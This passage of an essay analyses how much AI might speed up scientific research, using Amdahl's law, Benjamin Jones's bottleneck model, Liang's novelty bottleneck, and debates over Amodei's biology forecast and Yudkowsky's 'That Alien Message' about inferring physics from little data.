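It is easy to find a pattern in five cases once the results are known, and these cases don't divide neatly, since fusion had a perfectly clear test and the bomb's designers had to solve a problem they had not foreseen. Still, the three fast projects all began after somebody had made the main discovery. A century of progress in a whole field would have to include such discoveries, which nobody can schedule, as well as the engineering that follows them. The vaccines are therefore better evidence of how fast people can develop and test an idea than of how fast they can find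 one.

### Could the discoveries themselves have come sooner?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that more talented researchers could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. He estimates that the field now makes about one a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of its progress. He reasons that the same few people make many of them, often on small budgets, and that many "could have been made" years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. By his account, the defence was known from the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could be used for gene editing.

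The history of CRISPR supports his argument less than that suggests. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, whose function they did not know. The clue came in 2005, when three groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. To see the match, they needed databases of viral and bacterial genomes, which hardly existed in 1987. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that bacteria use the system to defend themselves against viruses, and in 2012 researchers showed that they could direct its cutting enzyme to a chosen sequence. Counting from 2007, the avoidable delay was at most five years, and researchers spent part of that time working out how the system functioned. Two teams reached the 2012 result independently, as one would expect if what they needed had only just become available.

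A broader test is how often several people discover the same thing at about the same time. If this is usual, the timing of discoveries probably depends on what earlier work has made possible, and extra researchers would mostly duplicate each other. If it is rare, many ideas may be undiscovered only because nobody has looked for them.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* finds that scientists doing ordinary research rarely make the same discovery independently. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of scientists said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects would eventually be scooped. A study of protein structures put the rate at 2.9%. If the chance of someone else making a discovery stays at 2% to 3% a year, probably nobody will make it in the next 20 years. At 10% a year, Clancy's illustrative figure for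 important ideas, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years drops to 12%.

Important inventions seem to be different. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) covers about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105, more than one inventor had described a workable idea or made a serious attempt, and for 72, more than one had succeeded or come close. Potter had to judge which efforts were independent, and the list leaves out anything not yet invented. Clancy suspects that ideas are most at risk of neglect when their importance becomes obvious only afterwards. CRISPR was one such idea, so Amodei may be right that more or better researchers would find others like it.

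Potter later asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible. (Roughly) Daily reports that 18% could plausibly have come more than a century earlier, but all except one of these dated from before 1900. Three-quarters of the inventions made since 1900 appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward to make. Inventors were held back more often by a lack of technology than by a lack of science. The aeroplane, for example, needed a light enough engine, not a new theory of flight. Medical inventions had the longest delays, which gives Amodei's argument some support. However, almost any invention looks straightforward in hindsight, and Potter acknowledges that the dates are an AI's guesses.

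Mathematics is a useful comparison because it needs few instruments. Clancy recounts that when the Cold War ended, American mathematicians found that their Soviet colleagues had spent decades on results unknown in the West. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, while Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems. In this case, the Americans lacked ideas that more thinking could have supplied.

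When discoveries depend on tools, quicker insight helps only up to a point. Suppose a field needs five discoveries in a row, and each takes five years of building tools and then ten years before somebody notices what the tools make possible, for a total of 75 years. Researchers who noticed immediately would finish in 25 years, three times as fast, but to go any faster they would also have to build the tools faster. Amodei replies that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel, although CRISPR had to wait for cheap sequencing.

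## Calculating how far the remaining slow tasks limit a speed-up

In the example of five discoveries in a row, building tools took a third of the time, so quicker insight could at most triple the pace. Computer engineers call this calculation Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. With an estimate of the share of research time that AI cannot shorten, the same calculation gives an upper limit on how much AI can speed up research.

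### Amdahl's law

Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on tasks AI can speed up, and S the factor by which AI speeds them up. The other tasks take as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − f + f/S, so

speed-up factor = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose AI can speed up nine years of the work in a ten-year project, so that f = 0.9. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the nine years shrink to 0.9. The whole project then takes 1.9 years, which is about 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its part instantly, the year of work it can't speed up remains, so the project goes ten times as fast.

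| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A forecaster can also start with a target speed-up and calculate how much of the work AI has to speed up to reach it. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the work, even if it does that part instantly. If AI works 20 times as fast as people, it has to speed up about 95%, and if it works only ten times as fast, it has to speed up everything.

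When a tool speeds up only a small share of the work, its speed hardly matters. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of an AI that writes designs 20 times as fast as engineers, in a project where writing takes 20% of the time. The whole project goes 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 1.25. The 20% is an illustrative assumption, and an AI that also helped with debugging and checking would speed up a larger share of the work.

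Most projects contain several kinds of work that speed up by different amounts. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends the formula to cover them:

speed-up factor = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

Each w is one part's share of the original time, and each s is that part's speed-up. Suppose a project spends 40% of its time on analysis, 30% on laboratory work and 30% on waiting for results. If AI makes the analysis 50 times as fast, the laboratory work goes three times as fast, and the wait does not change, the whole project goes about 2.5 times as fast. Making the analysis infinitely fast would barely change this, but halving the wait would make the project 3.9 times as fast.

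Amdahl's law also limits what extra copies of an AI can achieve. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of AI agents of different sizes on the same jobs. Larger teams gained almost no speed on jobs whose steps depended heavily on one another. Even on easily divided jobs, the gains stayed well below the law's limit, so the formula is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction.

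The formula assumes that tasks follow one another, but *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that real ones often don't. If a company spends four years building a factory during a six-year trial, building the factory faster saves no time. In 2020, vaccine makers saved months by overlapping steps, without speeding up the steps themselves. The formula should therefore use a task's share of the longest chain of tasks that have to wait for one another, which may differ a lot from its share of all the hours that people work.

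### Benjamin Jones's model

Amdahl's law takes the resources devoted to each task as given. But a laboratory that no longer has to pay people to analyse data can spend the money on something else. Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, allows for this in a model of research on a fixed budget. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The speed-up depends on the share of tasks that machines do, on how good machines are at them, and on a number called theta (θ), which describes how badly a weak task holds back the rest. In symbols,

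rate of progress = A × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task, and A covers everything else, including how hard the field has become.

Theta determines what kind of average this is. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one of them becomes a million times better. With θ = 1, the formula is an ordinary average and gives about 500,000. With θ = 0, it is the geometric mean and gives 1,000. With θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean and gives just under 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the output of the worse task, which is still 1. Whenever θ is below zero, there is a limit to how much a field can gain from improving only some of its tasks.

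Jones mostly uses θ = −1. US and OECD figures put wages at about two-thirds of research spending, so he assigns the remaining third to machines, though he notes that much of it pays for buildings and materials. Let k be the machines' share of spending and ρ (rho) the fraction of today's human tasks that people would still do. If machines became infinitely good at everything else, then

speed-up factor = (1 / (ρ(1 − k)))^((θ − 1)/θ)

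With θ = −1, the exponent is 2. ρ(1 − k) is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks people would still do. In the table, the last column follows from Jones's formulas, and the third column applies Amdahl's law to the same share.

| What becomes infinitely good | Share of spending on the remaining tasks | Amdahl's law | Jones, θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, covering half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
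| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| The same, plus 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, plus 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 3 | 9 |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |

Even the smallest of these factors, 1.44, would raise growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6% if it applied to the whole economy and lasted. After 150 years, people would be nearly 50 times as rich as they are today, instead of about 15 times.

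The table shows that taking over more tasks helps far more than getting better at the same ones. However good AI is, it has to take over about 53% of today's human tasks to give a tenfold speed-up. At half, the limit is ninefold. The more tasks AI takes over beyond 53%, the less productive the machines need to be. Jones calculates that at 60%, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now to give a tenfold speed-up. At 80%, they would need to be only about ten times as productive.

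Automating more tasks speeds up research much less if the machines themselves don't improve. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks today and account for a third of research spending. If they took over the other half and were as cost-effective at those tasks as they are at their current ones, research would go only 2.25 times as fast.

The figure of 225 needs similar care because it assumes infinitely productive machines. If AI took over 90% of human tasks and machines became 100 times as productive, the formula for finite improvements would give a factor of about 59. If machines became ten times as productive, the factor would be about 14.

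All these figures describe the first jump in the pace. Later gains will be smaller if each advance makes the next one harder, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips and for the US economy. Jones expects smaller later gains in both.

### Why automating 90% gives 10 or 225

The two calculations differ partly because they apply the 90% to different things. In the Amdahl example, AI speeds up 90% of all the work. In Jones's example, AI takes over 90% of the tasks people now do, and today's machines also become infinitely good. People account for two-thirds of the spending, so the tenth of their tasks that remains is one-fifteenth of the total, and Amdahl's law would give a 15-fold speed-up.

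The rest of the gap comes from moving money to the tasks that remain. Suppose a project has ten tasks, done one after another, each taking a year and costing $1 million. If AI does nine of them instantly and for free, the project takes one year instead of ten, a tenfold speed-up, and the laboratory has $9 million left over. If it spends the whole $10 million on the last task, and ten times the money gets that task done ten times as fast, the project takes about five weeks. It is then 100 times as fast as it was originally, which is the square of the tenfold speed-up. Jones's 225 is the square of 15 for the same reason.

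That second tenfold gain depends on what the last task is. If the task is to examine a million samples, ten laboratories can probably do it in about a tenth of the time. If it is to watch patients for a year after treatment, the extra $9 million makes no difference, and the project goes only ten times as fast. Many tasks include both divisible work and a fixed wait. If half of the last year is a fixed wait and money can shorten the other half tenfold, the task takes 0.55 years and the project goes about 18 times as fast, rather than 100 times.

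Even without a fixed wait, ten times the money rarely makes a task go ten times as fast. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of this kind of research, cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. One reason is that people working on the same problem get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. If ten times the money made the last task only about three times as fast, the project would go about 30 times as fast instead of 100.

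A fixed wait limits a speed-up less when projects do not depend on one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that lags of a few years between research and its results would delay but not prevent a century of progress in a decade. This holds when drugs can go through trials in parallel, because ten times as many can start each year and, after the usual wait, ten times as many will finish. The argument fails when steps must happen in sequence, because the wait recurs at each step.

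So before using Jones's formula for a field, we need to know how much of the work left over by AI can be sped up with money. If fixed waits dominate the field, the Amdahl column is safer to use.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The limit on the speed-up depends heavily on θ. With 90% of human tasks automated and infinitely good machines, the limit is 3,375 if θ = −1/2 and 225 if θ = −1, and it approaches 15 as θ falls towards minus infinity. At θ = 0 there is no limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a formula with θ = 0. It raises cognitive work to the power of 0.7, a figure based on labour's share of US research spending. Leaving aside the paper's separate exponent for total research effort, a thousand times as much cognitive work, with everything physical unchanged, would then speed up progress about 126-fold. With the same shares but θ = −1, the limit would be 3.3.

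The main evidence for θ = −1 comes from human teams. *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) presents a way to work out how much each member contributes to the citations a team receives, and applies it separately to hundreds of fields of science and technology. As Jones summarises the results, θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. With θ = −1, if one scientist would usually earn 10 citations and another 90, the pair together would be expected to earn about 18, rather than the ordinary average of 50, because the weaker partner counts for much more than the stronger one.

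That finding is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones acknowledges in a footnote that the study varied the people, not the machines, though he thinks the same principle applies. But co-authors don't correspond to separate tasks. Two scientists may both work on every part of a paper, whereas an AI might do all of the statistics and none of the experiment. The study also measured citations, which depend on reputation and field size as well as on what a team found. Theta might be higher or lower for machines, and we can't tell which from a study of teams.

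Jones has other reasons to think that θ is low. In many projects, as with a rocket, one failed step ruins the whole. He also asks whether progress took off when machines became vastly better than people at some important task. In a minute, computers can invert matrices that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. The fall in the cost of reading genomes, described earlier, fits the same pattern. These cases are strong evidence against θ = 1. They are weaker evidence for choosing between θ = −1 and θ = −1/2, because nobody knows what share of the research those tasks made up, and a small share would limit the gain in much the same way as a low θ.

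In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure more directly whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power in AI research itself. They used figures on wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 gives 0.5. If it is above 1, extra thinking can keep raising output without more computing power.

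Whitfill and Wu's answer was 2.58 in one version of their model and about zero in the other. The first version treats computing power as a general resource, while the second counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models, which need more computing power as they grow. The first estimate suggests that thinking can easily replace computing power, and the second that it can't replace it at all. The 27 observations, from four companies, are hardly enough to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that if this ratio changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

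It seems best to forecast a range, because any single speed-up factor from Jones's model depends on the value chosen for theta, and for machines that choice is still mostly a guess.

### The novelty bottleneck

So far the slow tasks have been mostly physical. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that some of the thinking will stay slow too. In this model, a project consists of a large number of small decisions. Most are routine, meaning that an AI can infer from existing knowledge what the person in charge would want. A fraction ν (nu) are novel, and a person has to make them. People also have to check the AI's work, correct its mistakes and divide the project into pieces. If E is the number of decisions, then

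human effort = (ν + c) × E

where c is the average time per decision that goes on checking, correcting and dividing up. Better AI reduces ν and c, but a project twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. If the novel decisions have to follow one another, ν plays the part of the slow share in Amdahl's law.

One reason to keep checking an AI's work is that small error rates compound. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the chance is 0.6%. So someone has to check the work at intervals, and longer projects need more checks.

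Liang uses the model to interpret Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years. If about 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold, which matches the forecast. But Liang does not measure these shares. If they were 95% and 5%, the limit would be 20-fold, and the same progress could take as little as 2.5 to 5 years. The forecast is therefore consistent with a 10% bottleneck, but the match is not evidence that the bottleneck is that size.

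Liang acknowledges other weaknesses. The proportional growth of human effort is "assumed into the model", and the simulations only illustrate the assumptions. The result would fail if computers could both check the work automatically, as they can with a formal proof, and specify what to do next. It would also fail if an AI learned enough during a project that novel decisions became rarer. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to be wrong. The model does not cover an AI that chooses its own research questions.

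A more serious problem with using the tenfold limit to cap a forecast of powerful AI is that it holds only as long as people supply the insights at a human pace. Liang argues that extra copies of an AI can't shorten a chain of insights, because each insight depends on the one before. That seems plausible, but it concerns the number of minds and not their speed. Liang accepts that an AI thinking 100 times as fast as a person could compress a year of successive insights into a few days. Whether AI can supply those insights depends on its abilities, which a formula can't measure.

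Liang's limit on the speed-up may be too high, because the model leaves out the time taken by experiments, trials and all other physical processes. In a laboratory science, those delays add to the time people spend making decisions.

### Why economists and technologists seem so far apart

The economist Daron Acemoglu published one of the best-known low estimates of what AI will do for the economy. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote it as an increase over ten years of at most 0.55% in total factor productivity and 0.90% in GDP. An earlier draft of their chapter (2025) gave 0.66% for productivity. Liang gives a range of 0.53% to 0.66% and reports that the estimate is based on AI profitably automating about 4.6% of the tasks in the economy. Each of these figures amounts to less than a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year.

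Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with the views of the heads of AI companies. Amodei's forecast is the most specific. Hassabis has said that the time needed to design a drug might fall from an average of ten years to months or even weeks. They also mention Charles Jones's thought experiment about what would follow if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. They advise discounting the chief executives' views somewhat, because optimism helps companies raise money.

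The two camps are mostly answering different questions. Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI doing existing jobs more cheaply, and left out any change to science on the grounds that large advances of that kind "do not seem likely" within ten years. The low figure is therefore not evidence that science will not speed up, because Acemoglu assumed that it would not. A forecast of faster biology also does not imply much faster economic growth within the decade, since people still have to turn discoveries into products and use them.

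Agrawal and colleagues report that Charles Jones has since become more cautious. In a 2026 paper, he calculates that automating all cognitive labour, which makes up about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50% even if the machines were infinitely productive. Amdahl's law gives the same figure, since 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. Another 2026 paper, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, models automation that spreads gradually. In their model, output is only 4% higher after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher after 40. Both calculations concern the whole economy, where much of the work is physical. A field of research in which thinking makes up nine-tenths of the work would have a much higher limit.

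People who agree that research has bottlenecks can also calculate their effects very differently. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages (choosing a question, having an idea, designing a test and carrying it out) and multiply the productivity of each to get overall productivity. They say that a bottleneck at any stage can hold science back, and their formula allows for this because zero productivity at one stage makes the total zero. But if AI made idea generation alone ten times as productive, their formula would give ten times the scientific productivity. Amdahl's law would give a factor of 1.3 for the same change if the four stages had originally taken equal time and followed one another.

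### Two common errors

Jones suggests estimating the share of tasks AI can do from tests such as PaperBench, in which AI systems tried to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The work was divided into 8,316 separate tasks, and in 2025 the best system could do about 21% of them. If all the tasks took equal time, Amdahl's law would have limited the speed-up to 1.27. That limit is reasonable for that system but not for later ones, because the share rises as AI improves, though forecasters often treat it as fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of AI research, in which each advance in technology also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do and so raises the limit. When that remaining share falls from 10% to 5%, the limit doubles under Amdahl's law and quadruples under Jones's model with θ = −1.

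The human share of the work can also grow. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, points out that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important work, partly because new tools create new tasks. Anyone who forecasts that the human share will keep shrinking has to explain why AI would be different.

It is also easy to measure the share at the wrong time. In the ten-year project where AI made nine years of work ten times as fast, the slow part was 10% of the original time but is more than half of the 1.9 years the project now takes. Calculating the speed-up compared with research before AI requires the original 10%. A survey of researchers who already use AI will find that waiting takes up much of their time, and putting that figure into the formula gives only the further speed-up possible from now on.

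The other common error is to apply one speed-up factor to every field. Jones expects far larger gains in mathematics and software than in drug development and particle physics, as does *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Even software research may be limited by inputs other than thought. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments and high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks in AI research.

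Averaging speed-ups across fields can overstate how much faster a technology that depends on several of them will arrive. Suppose a technology needs equal amounts of work from two fields, one after the other, and one field becomes 100 times as fast while the other becomes twice as fast. The average speed-up is 51 times, but the technology arrives only 3.9 times as fast because nearly all the remaining time is spent in the slower field. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, since slow tasks limit each field and slow fields then limit whatever depends on several of them. In his example of human health, a person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia, so a large increase in lifespan needs fast progress against many diseases at once.

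## Finding the experiments and waiting times that reasoning cannot replace

Forecasters who use Amdahl's law or Jones's model need to estimate how much of a field's work would stay slow. To do so, they have to ask, for each delay, whether researchers are waiting for an idea or for something to happen in the world.

### Limits on thought and limits set by the world

One test is to imagine researchers with unlimited time to think but no new observations. A mathematician could still find a proof, but a doctor could not find out whether a new drug damages the liver after two years, because nobody has taken it for that long. DeBardeleben (2026) makes the same distinction in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States: "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model."

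Many delays arise partly because experiments take time and partly because researchers don't know which ones to run. A chemist might spend a year on 50 failed reactions when a better theory might have led to the right one within five attempts. The time spent in the laboratory is therefore only an upper limit on the waiting that reasoning cannot eliminate.

Amodei takes an economist's approach. More intelligence may add little to a science that has run out of data, just as hiring more pilots adds little to an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that could hold back even a very capable AI, and expects most of them to become less limiting over time.

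| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Learning from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The paths of three bodies orbiting one another soon become unpredictable | Very little |
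| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Because of this loosening, any figure for the slow share of the work applies only to a particular date. The human constraints also differ in kind from the others, since a government could change an approval rule in a day but could not shorten the time it takes to collect two years of observations.

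### Amodei's case for tenfold faster biology

Amodei's forecast starts when what he calls powerful AI arrives, a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as people and runs in millions of copies. Many biologists doubt that AI would help much, since better analysis can't make up for poor data. Amodei answers that he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things, not a tool for analysing data.

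The argument depends on a few major discoveries, mostly broad techniques for observing or altering living things, that he credits with more than half of biology's progress. His examples include microscopes, genome sequencing, CRISPR, and optogenetics, which makes nerve cells fire when light shines on them. He thinks such techniques matter so much because they get around the complexity of biology and the shortage of data. He expects powerful AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as often, mainly because he thinks more talent would have made the past ones sooner. He adds that AlphaFold has already beaten decades of careful human modelling on one important problem. He concludes that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

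"Tenfold" is a loose summary of that forecast, since fifty years of progress in ten is a factor of 5 and a hundred in five is a factor of 20. Ten times the discoveries also may not mean ten times the progress. If these discoveries supplied half of all progress and the other half continued at its present pace, biology would go only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei answers that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from them. That may be true eventually, but the follow-up work also takes time, as it did after genome sequencing became cheap.

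Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent if each discovery has a minimum delay but any number can proceed at once, even though the first scenario averages at least 100 years of progress a year. Suppose every discovery takes at least three years of experiments. A thousand projects that start together would produce nothing in the first year, but all of them could finish by the end of the third. A century of progress in one year would require animal experiments and new laboratory equipment to work on almost the first try.

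Some of his predictions seem to need more than a century of progress. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and that reductions of 95% or more seem possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 87% in a century and by 95% in 148 years.

Clinical trials are a difficulty for Amodei's forecast. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need a huge study to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. A smaller trial could show that a much better drug works. He notes that regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, and thinks two months would have been justified. But giving two doses three weeks apart and then collecting two months of safety data takes nearly 12 weeks, so approval in two months would have meant accepting less evidence of safety.

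Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, points out that a drug's chance of success and the length of its trial are separate. For osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, tests on rats predict unusually well which drugs will work, and about 84% of the large final trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough patients to break a bone. Bone density gives an earlier sign of whether a drug works, but the effort to get it accepted as evidence took 12 years. Researchers could use fewer patients to test a drug that prevented nearly every fracture, as Amodei says, but they would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group.

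### How much could a better mind infer from existing data?

Some people think a sufficiently good mind would need far fewer experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, gives the fullest statement of this view in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as on ours. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over a month and a half they encode about 4 million binary digits. People work out that the digits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A new picture arrives every ten years, and by the fifth, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

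The senders turn out to be slow thinkers who are probably running humanity's universe on a computer. In half a billion years, which the senders experience as three days, humans learn enough to build nanomachines in the senders' world.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

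In principle, a small amount of data can rule out most possibilities. One bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty ideally chosen bits could therefore pick out one possibility in a million, and a photograph contains millions of bits. A perfect reasoner would consider every hypothesis a computer could express and give more weight to the simpler ones, which is called Solomonoff induction. This would take infinite computing power, but Yudkowsky uses it to show how far human scientists are from the theoretical limit.

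Most digits are not ideally chosen, though. Yudkowsky accepts that repeated information counts only once, and that a digit unrelated to a question can't help answer it. In 2023, titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, argued that a video of a falling apple soon runs into both problems. Once a viewer knows that the apple accelerates steadily, another 2,000 frames add almost nothing.

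The same frames fit many theories. The apple might fall because masses attract one another, because the ground pulls equally on everything, or because the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. One way to tell these apart is to check whether two apples attract each other, but the effect is far too small for a webcam to detect. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. (titotal's figure for the movement is about ten times too small, but the argument still holds.) In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction with a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance, in an enclosure that kept out the wind. The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from a tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit and from photographs of a solar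 eclipse.

The two writers are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky claimed only that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, and he has a point here, since Einstein himself started from the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same. But an engineer or a doctor needs to know which theory is right, not just have a list of candidates that includes it. Even the humans in the story depend on experiments. They learn much of the senders' physics from the senders' own papers, and they need the senders' laboratories to make proteins.

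Readers of the story tried a small version of it in 2022. *Alien Message contest solution* reports that they decoded an unexplained binary file in two days of the two weeks allowed. A commenter on *Contest*, the post that announced the challenge, was disappointed that the file used a trivial encoding. The file also came from a simple program, so decoding it is a poor guide to decoding something like a living cell.

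titotal agrees that an AI could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many experiments a better mind could skip.

### Chaotic systems

More data helps little when a system is chaotic, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would let a player predict only about four more bounces. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days for the same reason.

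Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that performance on some tasks has a limit that no amount of intelligence can raise. They accept that a chaotic system's statistics are often predictable even when its exact path is not. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that these limits would not prevent an AI from outsmarting humanity. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a good planner would choose plans that don't require impossible predictions.

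Engineers already design aircraft that fly safely through turbulence, although nobody can predict every eddy. Chaos is therefore a much greater obstacle to forecasting than to inventing, unless an invention depends on predicting the exact future state of a chaotic system. It is not clear how often medicine would need such predictions.

### Measurements nobody has made

Missing data is probably a bigger problem for biology than chaos. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* points out that no comparable collection exists for cancer, and that some of the necessary data will accumulate only as people age.

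*Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei, describes how little biologists can predict even about single cells. To learn whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene, they have to run the experiment. *E. coli* is the most widely studied microbe, but hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes still have unknown functions. The experiments are also slow. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day.

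*AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) goes further than Amodei and argues that some of the most important experiments are impossible at any budget because the instruments don't exist. To predict what a white blood cell will do next, a biologist would want to measure thousands of its molecules repeatedly without killing it. Glowing tags can follow only three or four proteins in a living cell. Sequencing can show the activity of thousands of genes, but it destroys the cell. Biologists can kill a fresh batch of cells at each time point and average the results, but the average may not match how any single cell behaved.

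Research on nerve signals did have a suitable instrument, the voltage clamp, which holds the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane steady and records the current this takes. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to work out how nerves produce electrical signals, and their equations from 1952 still predict nerve impulses. They spent weeks solving the equations by hand. A computer could now do that almost instantly, but it could not have supplied the measurements.

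### A project with four serial steps

A slow experiment delays a project most when several such experiments have to follow one another. Suppose a project has four serial steps, each with six months of planning and six months of experiment. Then

total time = number of steps × (planning time + experiment time)

| What changes | Steps | Planning per step | Experiment per step | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
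| Nothing | 4 | 6 months | 6 months | 4 years |
| AI makes planning instant | 4 | 0 | 6 months | 2 years |
| Better prediction also halves the number of steps | 2 | 0 | 6 months | 1 year |
| A new instrument also halves the experiment time | 2 | 0 | 3 months | 6 months |

Faster planning alone can't get the project below two years, as Amdahl's law predicts, but better prediction can, because it removes some of the experiments. A better mind could therefore finish much sooner even if nobody can speed up an individual experiment. A forecaster who treats today's experiments as a fixed share of the work will underestimate the speed-up if AI makes many of them unnecessary.

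Running experiments in parallel saves time if researchers can set up the later steps without waiting for the earlier results. Suppose each experiment has two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different experiment next. Four steps then involve 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible experiments. With instant planning, a laboratory that ran all 15 at once would finish in six months, though it would run almost four times as many as it needed. For a project with 20 steps, it would have to run about a million. Good predictions would reduce the number by ruling out unlikely outcomes. But if the second experiment needs a molecule or an animal that the first one produces, the laboratory has to wait.

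Simulation can replace some experiments once researchers have checked it against reality under similar conditions. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 candidates, simulations reduce them to 40, and the people in charge choose six to make. Only two of those fit into the instrument's schedule, and measuring them takes as long as it ever did. In biology, many researchers hope to build a virtual cell on which to run experiments, but McCarty notes that they first need much better measurements of real cells.

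New instruments can shorten experiments or make new ones possible, but people have to build them first. Suppose an instrument takes a year to build and cuts each experiment from six months to one. The project with two steps and instant planning would then take 14 months instead of 12, but a field that needs 100 such experiments in a row would take a little over nine years instead of 50.

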